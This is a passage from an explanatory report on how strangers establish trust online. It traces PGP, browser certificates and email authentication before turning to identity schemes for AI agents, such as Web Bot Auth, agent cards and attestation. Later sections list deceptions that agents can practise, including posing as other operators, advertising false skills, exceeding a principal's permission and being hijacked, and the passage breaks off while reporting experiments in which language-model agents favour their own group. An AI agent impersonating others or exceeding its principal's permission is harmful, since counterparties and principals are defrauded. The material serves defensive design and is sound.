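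Publishing signatures also reduced privacy. Each signature suggested that two people knew each other, and the keyservers kept the signature and its date permanently. Ulrich and colleagues could match clusters of signatures to social relationships. A journalist who wanted to encrypt messages to a source would have had good reason not to sign the source's key in public.

In the early 1990s, the PGP community feared that governments would force keyserver operators to replace people's keys, so it designed the servers to add information but never delete it. Anyone could attach a signature to anyone else's key, and keyservers around the world copied the signature to one another.

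In June 2019, unknown attackers used this design against two well-known contributors. They attached nearly 150,000 junk signatures to Hansen's key and about 55,000 to Daniel Kahn Gillmor's. GnuPG could barely function when it encountered either key. In *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, Gillmor reports that verifying one signed piece of software took 145 seconds of computing time instead of less than one. Hansen warned that the same attack on a software supplier's key could stop administrators from installing updates.

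The keyservers had no quick defence. Their operators couldn't delete the signatures, and nobody in the community felt qualified to overhaul the software. The network also had no central authority, which protected it from governments but meant that no one could make every operator install a new version.

GnuPG's developers instead changed the program to ignore, by default, all signatures by other people that came from keyservers. Koch (2019) announced the change that July in *GnuPG 2.2.17 released to mitigate attacks on keyservers*. A new keyserver asked people to confirm their email addresses before it published them, and initially left out other people's signatures. These changes stopped the flooding by dropping the public signatures that made up the web of trust.

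Some honest users lost a working system as a result. *Arch Linux impacted by new defaults in 2.2.17* (Kwapisiewicz, 2019) describes how Arch Linux, a version of the Linux operating system, verified new developers' keys. Its software accepted a key if three of the project's five or six master keys had signed it. The software fetched those signatures from the keyservers, and the new GnuPG discarded them.

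PGP itself is still in use. According to *Questions about web of trust, new keys* (Hansen, 2026), the most common real-world web of trust is probably a company that signs all its employees' keys so that they can recognise one another. Some software projects also use a master key to sign the keys for individual releases. In both cases, one issuer does the vouching that users were supposed to do for each other.

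### How a browser checks a website

A browser relies on a built-in list of certificate issuers, called the root list, rather than searching for a path through its user's acquaintances. When someone visits a bank's website, the site sends its certificate and the certificate of the issuer that signed it. The browser checks each signature until it reaches an issuer on the root list. It also checks that the domain name matches and that the certificates haven't expired. Finally, the site proves that it holds the secret key that matches its certificate.

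The user no longer has to rate or meet anyone, but now depends on every issuer on the list. Any issuer can normally sign a certificate for any domain, so a bank that chooses a careful issuer is still exposed to the careless ones. If a list had 100 issuers and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach that year would be 63 per cent.

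DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer that also served the government, had such a breach in 2011. Investigators found traces of the attack dating back to 17 June, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. They identified 531 false certificates for 344 domain names. The true number may be higher, because the attacker controlled all eight of the company's certificate servers and tampered with their logs, according to SecurityWeek.

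One of the certificates was for Google. With it, an attacker who could redirect internet traffic could place a server between Google and its users and read their messages without triggering a browser warning. *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch government* (2012) puts the number of affected internet addresses at 298,140. Most of the victims were in Iran.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, explains in *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* why it removed the issuer permanently instead of suspending it. DigiNotar had discovered and revoked some of the false certificates six weeks earlier without telling Mozilla, even though some were for Mozilla's own site for browser extensions. The extent of the breach was also unknown. Microsoft and Google stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates too, and the company went bankrupt that September.

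This was a boycott much like the one Greif attributes to the Maghribi traders, except that only a few companies had to take part. It also hurt DigiNotar's honest customers, including Dutch government services, which had to replace their certificates.

### Public logs and free certificates

After the DigiNotar breach, Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, to help catch false certificates earlier. Issuers submit certificates to these logs, and major browsers reject a new certificate without signed proof that log operators have received it. Domain owners such as Google can then watch the logs for certificates in their names that they never requested. A log can't stop a hacked issuer from signing a false certificate, but it makes the certificate harder to use for weeks unnoticed if the domain's owner is watching.

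The logs are built so that an operator can't quietly remove an entry. The operator calculates a short fingerprint for each certificate, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and keeps combining the results the same way until one fingerprint represents the whole log. Changing any certificate would change that final fingerprint. Each round halves the number of fingerprints, so proving that a particular certificate is in a log of a billion takes only about 30 fingerprints.

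Like the PGP keyservers, the public logs of web certificates never delete anything. They have avoided the flooding that hit the keyservers largely because they accept only certificates from recognised issuers, so an attacker can't fill them with junk from invented issuers. A public record that nobody can censor seems to need some control over who can write to it.

For many years, the main obstacle for honest sites was that getting a certificate was fairly expensive and tedious. In late 2015, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, began offering free, automatic certificates. The site's owner runs a program that proves control of the domain, for example by placing a random value from Let's Encrypt on the site. Let's Encrypt checks for the value and issues the certificate within minutes. The program repeats the process before the certificate expires.

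Let's Encrypt was itself a newcomer, so IdenTrust, an established issuer, vouched for it until the major root lists included it directly. The diamond club similarly let outsiders trade if a member guaranteed them.

Let's Encrypt issued its millionth certificate in March 2016, and by late 2025 it was often issuing ten million a day, according to its director, Josh Aas, quoted in Willison's *10 Years of Let's Encrypt*. The share of Firefox traffic using encrypted connections rose from 39 per cent at the start of 2016 to about 80 per cent. Aas (2025) writes in *A Note from our Executive Director* that Let's Encrypt now serves more than 700 million websites and that the encrypted share exceeds 95 per cent in many parts of the world. He doesn't claim all the credit for the increase, and browsers' warnings about unencrypted sites gave owners another reason to switch.

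Swindlers can get the free certificates too. A visitor to "paypa1-refunds.com" can have a secure connection to a thief, because the certificate proves only that the thief controls the domain name. dechonet's *Let's Encrypt Changed the Internet (for Better and Worse)* argues that few fraudsters would have paid $150 to certify a fake PayPal page that would last three days. But Friedman and Resnick showed that entry fees also keep out honest newcomers.

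The owners of the root lists hold most of the power to exclude. Tech Newsday's *Let’s Encrypt issues three billionth certificate* names Microsoft, Google, Apple, Mozilla, Oracle and BlackBerry among them. If one issuer turns a website away, the site can try another. But if the major browsers reject an issuer, its certificates become almost worthless.

Even a browser maker's power to remove an issuer has limits when the issuer is large enough. W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Let's Encrypt for websites* (2026) found in January that 60.7 per cent of all websites used Let's Encrypt. Removing DigiNotar disrupted one country's government, but a browser that dropped Let's Encrypt overnight would show warnings on about three in five websites. Users would probably change browsers before all the website owners changed issuers.

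### How email services check senders

Email was designed without a way to verify who sent a message. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) traces how its defences developed. From the 1990s, volunteers kept blocklists, shared lists of internet addresses that had sent spam. Anyone running a mail server could use one to refuse messages from those addresses. The criteria were fairly open, and listed senders could ask to be removed. But some lists blocked whole ranges of addresses, so honest senders could lose access because of spam from nearby addresses or because of their region.

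Address checks still stop a lot of spam. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) examines spam sent through home internet connections, which spammers use to hide its origin. Mail servers ended 36 per cent of the attempts before the sender had introduced itself, and another 40 per cent before it named a recipient. They rejected three quarters of the rest, so about 6 per cent of attempts succeeded. Those attempts still delivered 104,299 emails to about 940,000 recipients. Spammers can also move to a new home connection as soon as an address gets a bad reputation, whereas an honest company with one mail server can't.

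Names are a better basis for a lasting reputation, but only if others can't use them. Suppose the glove wholesaler from the opening example has its own domain and sends an offer to the dental practice. The practice's email service can check the sender in three steps:

1. Under SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the wholesaler publishes a list of servers that may send mail for its domain. The email service checks whether the message came from one of them.
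2. Under DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the wholesaler's server signs the message. The email service checks the signature with a public key that the wholesaler has published for its domain.
3. Under DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance), the email service confirms that at least one of these checks passed for the domain shown in the "From" line. If neither did, the wholesaler's published policy tells the service whether to deliver the message, treat it as suspicious or reject it.

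Without the last step, an impostor could pass SPF using their own domain and still show the reader the wholesaler's name, because SPF checks a return address that most readers never see.

A careless setup can let impostors pass anyway. Many small firms rent space on a hosting company's servers and authorise all those servers to send their mail. Another customer of the same host may then be able to send mail in those firms' names and pass SPF. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) recommends that hosts stop customers from connecting directly to outside mail servers and check which domains each account may use. *Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us* (2023) describes another attack, in which researchers exploited flaws in email forwarding to forge addresses that SPF, DKIM and DMARC all protected.

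These standards existed for years before the largest email services made many senders use them. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* set out rules for anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. From February 2024, Google and Yahoo required such bulk senders to use all three standards, offer one-click unsubscribing and keep spam complaints below 0.3 per cent. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that an earlier Gmail rule requiring some form of authentication had already reduced unauthenticated messages by 75 per cent.

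The new rules quickly changed senders' behaviour. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that 2.5 million domains added authentication or DMARC records in the first 60 days of 2024. Google counted 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages that year, a drop of 65 per cent. If both figures cover the same mail, the number of unauthenticated messages fell from about 408 billion to about 143 billion.

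Fraud didn't necessarily fall by 65 per cent, because spammers who register a domain and set up all three standards no longer count as unauthenticated. The complaint limit helps with these spammers, because it concerns what senders do with a name after proving that it's theirs.

Gmail began enforcing the rules more strictly in November 2025, delaying or permanently rejecting mail that broke them, according to Lilley (2025). The requirements were still in place in August 2026, when Palisade last checked them for *Google's stricter email sender rules (Nov 2025)*. AutoSPF, which sells tools for meeting such rules, expects Google, Yahoo and Microsoft to tighten them further.

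### Can small senders still reach an inbox?

Anyone can still set up a mail server and send a message to a stranger without joining a network or signing a contract. But Gamba and colleagues argue that a few large services now effectively decide whose mail arrives. As Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo grew, they trained filters on far more messages than any smaller service could collect. Senders don't learn from these filters why a message failed to reach the inbox. The main industry forum for delivery and abuse standards restricts its membership and keeps its proceedings private.

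The published rules aren't the main difficulty for small senders. Mailgun, an email company, says that many low-volume senders had little to change in 2024. Google also explains some of its refusals through error codes, listed in its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, which show a bulk sender, for instance, that SPF authentication failed and how to fix it. Authentication records like SPF resemble an open credential because anyone with a domain can publish them without an existing sender's approval.

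A small sender's email can meet all the published requirements and still go to the spam folder, with no error code to explain why. *GnuPG 2.2.17 リリース* (text.baldanders.info, 2019) reports that its writer learned late about GnuPG's response to the keyserver attack because Gmail had filed the announcement as spam, even though Koch had signed it with PGP. One case is little evidence of how often this happens, and the cause may have been ordinary, such as a mailing list's settings. It does show that an email service can treat a message as spam even when the recipient wants it and the sender can prove they wrote it.

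Small senders also suffer for what others do on the same network. In the study of home connections, one error message sent to spammers included the words "part of their network is on our block list". An honest firm on that network could get the same reply.

Losing access to one large service can cut a sender off from a large share of its readers. Leiding and Dähn found that just three organisations ran 46.77 per cent of the working mailboxes in their PGP sample, and Gmail addresses alone made up a quarter. These shares are surprisingly high, since people who published PGP keys might be more willing than most to avoid the big providers. The sample is more than ten years old and doesn't represent email users in general, so these figures aren't current market shares.

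The evidence suggests that large receivers have great power over delivery, but it doesn't establish how much honest mail they block. Measuring that would take a controlled test, such as sending the same wanted messages from old and new domains with the same authentication. Google says it stops more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware, but that figure leaves out honest messages blocked by mistake.

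Users did get better inboxes, as Gamba and colleagues accept, but they don't claim that better filtering required moving decisions out of public view. The older system was also sometimes unfair to small senders, as when it blocked whole regions, but a sender on a public blocklist could at least find out it was listed and dispute the listing.

### Why closed circles stayed uncommon

Impersonation mostly led people on these networks to rely on shared certificate issuers and powerful email receivers. Closed circles formed mainly inside organisations, such as companies whose employees accept only keys signed by their employer.

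| Network | Who vouches for a stranger | What a newcomer needs | Who has the most power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGP's web of trust | Other users | Signatures from people whom others trust | Each user |
| Web certificates | Issuers on the browser's root list | Control of a domain | Browser and operating system makers |
| Email | The sender's own domain records | Authentication and a good reputation | Large email services |

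Nobody could exclude a newcomer from PGP, yet it was the hardest of these systems to join in a useful way. Anyone could upload a key with no signatures to any keyserver, but almost nobody had a reason to trust it. Web certificates are much easier for a newcomer to get, even though they rely on a central list of issuers. Central control over who can vouch for others can therefore make a network more open to strangers, as long as the approved issuers vouch for anyone who meets simple conditions.

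Automation explains much of the difference. Let's Encrypt can check control of a domain without a person's help, so adding a small website costs it almost nothing. Correspondent banks had to spend nearly as much checking a small bank as a large one, and dropped many small ones. But the web's check is cheap partly because it covers only control of the domain. If issuers had to verify that every online shop would deliver its goods, they could not give free certificates to 700 million sites.

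The companies in control also had reasons to accept strangers. People use email partly to hear from customers, employers and relatives who have never written to them, so an email service that accepted only known senders would be much less useful. A browser that opened only its maker's favourite sites would soon lose its users. Good filters and cheap certificates let these companies keep most of the benefits of openness while removing some of the fraud.

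Users of an open system can still have little influence over its rules, and Gamba and colleagues see this starting to happen with AI agents. The Agentic AI Foundation governs the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data. Companies that provide AI platforms sit on the foundation's governing board, while user organisations have no formal standing. An agent could therefore be free to use the protocol even though its principal has no say in how it changes.

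### Where agents differ

A web certificate is most useful when the visitor already knows which name to look for. Someone who types in their bank's address wants to know that they have reached the bank, not whether the bank is honest. The dental practice's agent has never heard of the wholesaler, so proof of the wholesaler's domain would help it much less. Designs that use certificates for agents need something more for a first deal between strangers.

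Certificates also became common without most visitors having to do anything. A website identifies itself to the browser, while the person reading it can stay anonymous. Many of the refusals that agents meet today happen because the site's owner wants the visitor to be identified instead. A few browser makers could bring certificates to almost everyone, but supporters of a credential for agents would have to persuade millions of site owners to accept it.

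An email service's mistakes can do less harm than an agent's. It can put a doubtful message in the spam folder, where the recipient can still find it, but an agent must either send a payment or not. Email services also see enough mail to judge senders statistically. At a complaint rate of 0.3 per cent, a sender of 5,000 messages draws 15 complaints, enough to show a pattern. A wholesaler's agent that has made 20 sales would have a complaint rate of 5 per cent after one customer complained, and that customer might be lying.

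Agents could revive some of the parts of PGP that people disliked. An agent can compare thousands of signature chains and keep its ratings up to date, so the effort that discouraged human users matters less. But it still needs a reason to trust the people or agents at the start of those chains. PGP users often got that reason by meeting in person, which software can't do for them. Software can also produce junk signatures even faster than the attackers did in 2019.

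Businesses may also have less reason to accept outside agents than email services had to accept mail from strangers. A shopping platform that turns away an outside agent may keep the sale for its own agent, whereas Google earns nothing by blocking a harmless personal email from a stranger.

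## How does an AI agent prove who it is, and to whom?

Web Bot Auth, the main scheme for identifying agents to websites, signs web requests in roughly the way DKIM signs email. Sites check the signature instead of an internet address, so the scheme also works for small operators who have no addresses of their own.

### How a site checks a signed request

Suppose the dental practice's agent runs on a service that owns the domain helper.example, and it wants a page from the glove wholesaler's site. The current draft of the standard is Meunier and Major (2026), *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Under the draft, the check goes as follows:

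1. The operator generates a pair of keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other in a key directory, a short file at a fixed location on helper.example.
2. Before each request, the agent uses the secret key to sign the wholesaler's domain, the location of the key directory, the time, an expiry time, a fingerprint of the key, and a tag that marks the signature as Web Bot Auth.
3. The agent adds three lines to the request. They contain the signature, a list of what it covers, and the location of the directory.
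4. The wholesaler's site fetches the directory over an encrypted connection, finds the key with the right fingerprint and checks the signature. It keeps a copy of the directory for later requests.
5. If the signature is valid and hasn't expired, the site knows that someone with a key published by helper.example signed the request. The site then decides what to allow.

The agent's signature covers the wholesaler's domain, so nobody can use it at another site. The expiry time limits replay, in which someone copies a signed request and sends it again. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that Cloudflare, which checks signatures for the sites behind it, suggests about a minute because it doesn't check for repeated requests.

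The minimum signature doesn't cover the page requested or anything the agent sends with the request. Anyone who copies the signature can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. That matters little for an agent that reads price lists. But an order for gloves usually puts the quantity and delivery address in the body of the request, which the signature covers only if the agent adds a fingerprint of the body. Meunier and Major made the fingerprint optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages.

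The site identifies the agent by its directory's web address, not its key, so the operator can replace its keys and the site will still recognize the agent. But the site has to record which directory each key came from. Otherwise an attacker could get the site to store a key from the attacker's own directory, then send a request that names OpenAI's directory but is signed with the attacker's key. A site that searched its stored keys by fingerprint alone would find a match and attribute the request to OpenAI, which would have no way of noticing.

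The draft has no quick remedy for a stolen key. The operator can delete the key from its directory, but a site that refreshes its copy once a day may accept the thief's requests for up to a day.

Nobody has to approve a new agent, since anyone who can publish a file on the web can publish a key. Anyone can also abandon one key directory and start another, so a bad record under Web Bot Auth is about as easy to escape as one in Friedman and Resnick's game, where players could take a new name whenever they liked. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest agents that want sites to recognise them when they return. A signature lets a site recognise an agent it has seen before, but gives it no reason to trust one on a first visit.

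### Lists of recognised agents

Anyone can have a valid signature, so Cloudflare keeps a directory of the agents it recognises. In August 2025 it added a category called signed agents. Lee's *The age of agents* lists three conditions for joining: the agent generally takes instructions from end users instead of a single company, the platform it runs on signs its requests, and it follows Cloudflare's policy. The first four members were ChatGPT agent; Goose, an open-source agent from the company Block; and Browserbase and Anchor Browser, which provide remote browsers for software to control. Cloudflare planned to let its enterprise customers set one security rule for all signed agents.

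Operators apply to join Cloudflare's list through a form. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, a critical blog post, adds that they need a minimum volume of traffic and that Cloudflare removes them if they become inactive. An agent that buys supplies for one dental practice could have too little traffic to qualify. It might still be recognised if it ran on a platform like Browserbase, which signs requests on behalf of its customers. Browserbase compares this identity to a passport, whose usefulness depends on how many partners accept it.

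Agents that share a platform's signature also share its reputation. If one customer in a thousand uses the platform to test stolen passwords, a site that sees only the platform's name must either accept or refuse all thousand. A platform can avoid this by giving each customer a separate key. Amazon's AgentCore, a platform where firms build and run agents, planned to do this, according to Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025).

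Another remedy is to identify the user's account. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a control that Cloudflare introduced in November 2026, which lets a site act against one abusive user of a shared agent. It uses a Hashed User ID, a scrambled code for the account. This resembles the identifier that Friedman and Resnick preferred, which stays the same but doesn't reveal a real name. It will deter abuse only if the agent's operator makes it hard for a banned user to open another account. But if the code were the same at every site, sites could combine their records about a person. Meunier and Major discourage signing keys tied to individuals for much the same reason.

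Sites that don't use Cloudflare need another way to find the agents they want. In October 2025 Cloudflare proposed an open format for lists of agent keys. Each list is a text file with the web address of one key directory per line, and anyone can publish one. One curator might list research crawlers and another shopping agents, and a site could import both. An operator can also publish a card with its name, contact details, purpose and expected rate of requests, though nobody else checks these details. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) is a June version of the proposal, which the working group had not adopted.

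These lists resemble the root lists in browsers, except that each site can choose its own. A newcomer might need to get onto only one popular list. But a site that accepts agents from any of five lists depends on the most careless of the five curators, much as a bank is exposed to the most careless certificate issuer. If most site owners keep their traffic provider's default list, the open format will make little difference to newcomers.

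### How far Web Bot Auth has spread

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025. By then, OpenAI had already started signing requests from Operator, its browsing agent. The IETF approved a working group that October, and the group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026. The draft isn't a finished standard yet, and this version expires on 5 March 2027.

Companies are already using the draft. Rijo writes that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's AgentCore sign their requests, and that Vercel, Shopify and Stytch have added support. Google signs only some of its agent's requests and calls its system experimental. It advises sites to keep checking internet addresses by default and to treat signatures as a supplement.

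Meta began signing some requests from Muse, its personal agent, around 12 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, credits Jérôme Segura, a researcher at DataDome, with the finding. Muse browses and shops from cloud servers and had not identified itself before. Segura saw relatively few signed requests and gave no count, and Meta had not announced the change. A site that refused every unsigned request that month would therefore have turned away most of Muse's genuine visits.

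Meunier and Major warn against inferring much from a missing signature, since most web requests have none. If a site can't reach an agent's key directory, they say it should treat the request as unverified rather than false and use its existing checks.

### What other credentials vouch for

Web Bot Auth identifies an agent that visits a website. Two agents that deal with each other directly may use the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced. Each agent has an agent card, a file on the web that lists its name, address, skills and accepted ways of signing in. The operator can sign the card so that others can detect changes. But Otsuka and colleagues point out that the operator also writes the card, and no third party checks its claims. The glove seller could advertise any product on its card.

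*InterSAGE* proposes replacing such claims with a separate credential for each skill, signed by whoever distributes the skill and tied to one agent so that others can't copy it. It also has separate signatures for an agent's developer, its code, its operator and the setting it runs in, so someone who broke into the operator's systems couldn't pass off different code as the developer's. The proposal has no published performance tests yet.

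The Agent Name Service gives an agent a name based on a domain, like a website's. A registry checks that the applicant controls the domain, then issues a certificate that links the agent to it. *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (Rodriguez, 2026) proposes names that also include what an agent does, such as approving invoices, and stay the same when the agent moves to another server. The domain's owner would sign a statement of the agent's abilities and could make it valid for only one named recipient. Either system could confirm that the glove seller's agent belongs to the wholesaler's domain, but that is of limited help to a practice that has never heard of the wholesaler.

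Payment networks can offer more, because they already have rules for disputes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard Agent Pay use the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth, and each network approves agents before merchants see them as trusted. Visa's protocol lets a merchant tell whether an approved agent is browsing or ready to pay, while Mastercard replaces the customer's card number with a token for use by a particular agent. Paying by card might also let the dental practice get its money back if the gloves never came. Neither network checks the wholesaler's honesty when it approves a buyer's agent, though a bank would have had to approve the wholesaler before it could take cards.

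A legal-entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for a company or other organisation. The Financial Stability Board encouraged correspondent banks to use it. Accredited issuers check an applicant's details against official records, charge a fee and publish the result. The practice could use an LEI to confirm that the wholesaler exists and where it is registered. But LEIs are public, so a swindler can quote someone else's. The practice would also need a signed statement connecting the agent to the wholesaler, which a newer digital version of the LEI can provide.

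Hardware attestation identifies the software an agent runs rather than the company behind it. A security chip in the agent's machine records a fingerprint of the software and signs it. A verifier compares the fingerprint with a list of approved ones and reports the result to the counterparty. The counterparty has to trust both the chip's maker and the verifier. A newcomer can rent a machine with a suitable chip, but its software will fail the check if the verifier has no approved fingerprint for it.

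| Credential | What it vouches for | Who issues it | Can a newcomer join without permission? | Is it accepted elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth signature | The request came from the holder of a published key | The operator | Yes | Any site can check it, but none has to honour it |
| Cloudflare signed agent | The agent's platform signs, and the agent follows Cloudflare's policy | Cloudflare | No | Other sites can import Cloudflare's list |
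| A2A agent card | The operator's own description of the agent | The operator | Yes | Any A2A agent can read it |
| Agent Name Service | The agent belongs to a domain | A name registry | Yes, with a domain | Where others trust the registry |
| Visa and Mastercard schemes | The network has approved the agent | The network | No | At merchants that support the scheme |
| Legal-entity identifier | The organisation exists and is registered | Accredited issuers | Yes, for organisations that pay the fee | Widely in finance |
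| Hardware attestation | A machine is running certain software | A verifier, relying on the chip maker | Only if the verifier knows the software | Where others trust the verifier |

The credentials that are easiest to get are also the weakest evidence of how an agent will behave. The payment networks offer the best chance of recovering money, but an agent needs their approval. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), an open credential for organisations, falls in between. It gives a victim someone to sue, but a student with a single translation agent might find the fee hard to justify.

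### Taking a credential to another network

A firm can usually identify its own agents well, but identification becomes difficult when one of them deals with an agent from a firm that uses different credential issuers. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (Segat, 2026) examines whether existing identity systems could handle unplanned meetings of this kind. A suitable system would have to work without a person logging in, support millions of short-lived programs, remove bad members quickly, and prevent any one party from shutting out another.

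OpenID Federation, one of the systems Segat considers, lets organisations accept each other's credentials if both trace back to an authority they trust. Brazil's open banking scheme and Italy's digital identity wallet use it. But both organisations must first join the federation manually. This works for a known group of banks, but not for a dental practice whose agent has just received an offer from a wholesaler in another city.

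Large cloud providers use a method called token exchange. With it, the practice's agent would present its credential to the wholesaler's system and receive a temporary pass, which might let it request quotes for an hour. The wholesaler controls what the pass allows, but first has to register the issuer of the practice's credential. If each of 1,000 firms had its own issuer and registered all the others, they would need 999,000 registrations. If they each registered one shared authority instead, they would need only 1,000, but that authority would decide who could take part.

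Segat prefers to build on SPIRE, open-source software that checks programs and gives them short-lived credentials. Another organisation can use an ordinary encrypted web connection to fetch the keys for verifying those credentials, with no prior arrangement. Free web certificates have therefore solved much of the problem of obtaining a stranger's keys. But SPIRE accepts or rejects another organisation as a whole, and it can inspect a program only from the machine the program runs on.

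Four pieces are missing, according to Segat:

- a way to attest a particular program in another organisation;
- token exchange for SPIRE, so that an outsider gets only limited access;
- a shared record of members, their keys and the verifiers they accept, which no single member controls;
- a better way to revoke credentials than waiting for them to expire.

Segat would keep the shared record on a distributed ledger, a database that many parties maintain together. Nobody has built the full design, and Segat doesn't specify which ledger to use or how members would control it. A ledger would stop one member from secretly removing another, but the existing members could still agree to keep out a rival, so the admission rules would matter more than the technology.

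### What a valid credential cannot show

Even if all these systems work, the practice's agent can confirm that the glove offer came from an approved agent of a registered wholesaler, but not that the wholesaler intends to send the gloves. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature doesn't show who operates an agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, likewise argues that knowing who is making a request doesn't settle whether to accept it.

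If someone hijacked the seller's agent, neither a signature nor attestation would reveal it, because the agent's key and software would be unchanged. A signature also doesn't show that only one copy of the agent is running. Otsuka and colleagues report that 45.6 per cent of organisations run agents on shared access keys. A chip that never releases its secret key prevents anyone from copying the key to another machine, but copies of the agent elsewhere could still send their messages to the chip's machine for signing. This matters if the practice limits each seller's agent to one unpaid order, since a hundred copies might each try to place one under a different name.

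The principal's consent to a particular deal is a separate matter. In an example from Meunier and Major, a person's agent uses a remote browser, and both sign the request. The browser's signature covers the agent's, which proves that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

Some newer access tokens name the user and the agent separately, so a site can see who is acting for whom. These tokens work for one step of delegation, but Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every recipient trace the permission back to the original person when one agent hands work to a second, and the second to a third.

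### Which defence fits which deception

*InterSAGE* lists six threats to agents and the design flaw behind each. For example, agents can lie about who built them because they rely on names they choose, and can deny what they did because nobody signs the records. The list doesn't include a properly identified seller who takes the money and sends nothing. Better identification makes it easier to sue such a seller, but other defences deal with the fraud more directly.

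| Deception | Defence that addresses it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Using another operator's name | A signature that matches the operator's published key | A similar-looking domain has a valid key too |
| Reusing a copied request | A short expiry time and a signature over the whole request | A thief with the key can sign new requests |
| Posing as many agents | An issuer that admits each person or company only once | Swindlers can borrow or buy other people's identities |
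| Advertising false skills | A credential from someone who has tested the agent | The agent may do worse on real work |
| Swapping the agent's software | Hardware attestation | Someone can hijack the approved software |
| Exceeding the principal's permission | A signed mandate for the deal, or fresh confirmation | The principal may approve without reading |
| Hijacking a genuine agent | Spending caps and fresh confirmation | Thefts below the cap get through |
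| Taking payment and sending nothing | Escrow, a deposit or a card refund | Someone has to settle disputes |
| Denying the deal afterwards | Signed receipts that both sides keep | A party can blame a stolen key |

An operator that fears only one of these deceptions doesn't need every defence. A news publisher worried about false names can rely on signatures, and a seller that takes payment before shipping may not care who runs the buyer's agent as long as the payment is valid. Demanding every credential for every request would shut out many honest newcomers and add little safety.

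### Limiting the action instead of refusing the agent

An organisation can also serve an agent it can't identify if the agent can't do much damage. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), by a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, recommends this approach to public services and established businesses. It advises them to check whatever evidence an agent carries about its operator and its permission. It also advises them to limit the action before anything important happens, by capping spending, checking again with the person the agent acts for, issuing a receipt and providing a way to undo the result.

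A spending cap and receipts together limit the loss from a hijacked agent. If the practice's agent may spend up to $500 a day, a hijacker can take at most $500 for each day that nobody notices. The practice could lose $2,500 if it reads its receipts once every five days, but $500 if it reads them daily. It might lose nothing if suppliers also let it cancel orders within two days. The receipts have to go straight to a person at the practice, since a hijacked agent could hide them.

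Asking a person to confirm each purchase can stop a bad one before it happens, but it takes time. If the agent made 40 purchases a day and each confirmation took 30 seconds, someone would spend 20 minutes a day approving orders, and would probably stop reading them carefully. The practice could instead require confirmation only for orders above $200 and payments to new suppliers. The glove offer would meet both conditions.

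Confirmation also requires a reliable way to reach the person. A tax office or a bank already has its customer's phone number. A wholesaler that has never dealt with the practice would have to ask the agent for a number, and a hijacked agent could supply the attacker's. For a first deal between strangers, the practice's bank is better placed to ask the person for confirmation.

Some actions are easier to reverse than others. A hotel can cancel a booking, and a wholesaler can wait a day before shipping. But once someone has read a patient's dental records, the disclosure can't be undone, so an unverified agent shouldn't have access to them.

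Caps are weaker against someone with many identities. If the wholesaler let each unverified agent order $50 of supplies before paying, a swindler with 1,000 identities could take $50,000. A limit of $1,000 a day on all such orders combined would contain the loss, but 20 fake orders would use it up, and honest newcomers couldn't order on credit for the rest of the day. The wholesaler could avoid this by taking payment first, but would then have to watch for stolen cards.

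Loosemore's briefing is somewhat inconsistent about agents without credentials. Its diagram of the checks for consequential requests includes the rule "No signature, no entry", but the text relies on limits to keep a service safe when software carries no evidence. The limits are more dependable, because Loosemore also expects some agents to work inside a customer's ordinary browser, where a service may be unable to tell them from the customer. A strict signature rule would encourage more agents to arrive that way. An organisation therefore has good reason to apply its limits to everyone and require signatures only where the stakes are high.

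The wholesaler could let any agent read its prices and place small prepaid orders. An agent with a signature could build a record under one name and gradually earn larger orders or time to pay. The wholesaler might always require the practice to confirm a change of delivery address on a large order. An honest newcomer could then become a known partner without an introduction or a place on anyone's list. It would still pay some of the dues that Friedman and Resnick described, because its first orders would be small and on worse terms.

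## Do AI agents favour partners they know, and does that help them cooperate?

Operators usually decide which partners an agent may deal with, but the agent often chooses among them. In experiments, most agents built on language models favoured their own group after watching its members favour one another. The group's name alone had much less effect, and some of the newest models shared evenly unless they had seen others favour their own group.

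### Why agents take sides

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models in about 4,400 small societies. A typical society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and a log recorded what each agent gave and received. Each agent then made a series of one-off decisions that differed in a single respect, such as whether it could see the log.

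Favouritism here means the points an agent gave to the candidate from its own group minus the points it gave to the other candidate. When agents couldn't keep any points, group names without a log typically added about 6 points of favouritism. When they could keep points, the names added only about 2. Earlier experiments hadn't let agents keep points, so Chen thinks they exaggerated the effect of group names.

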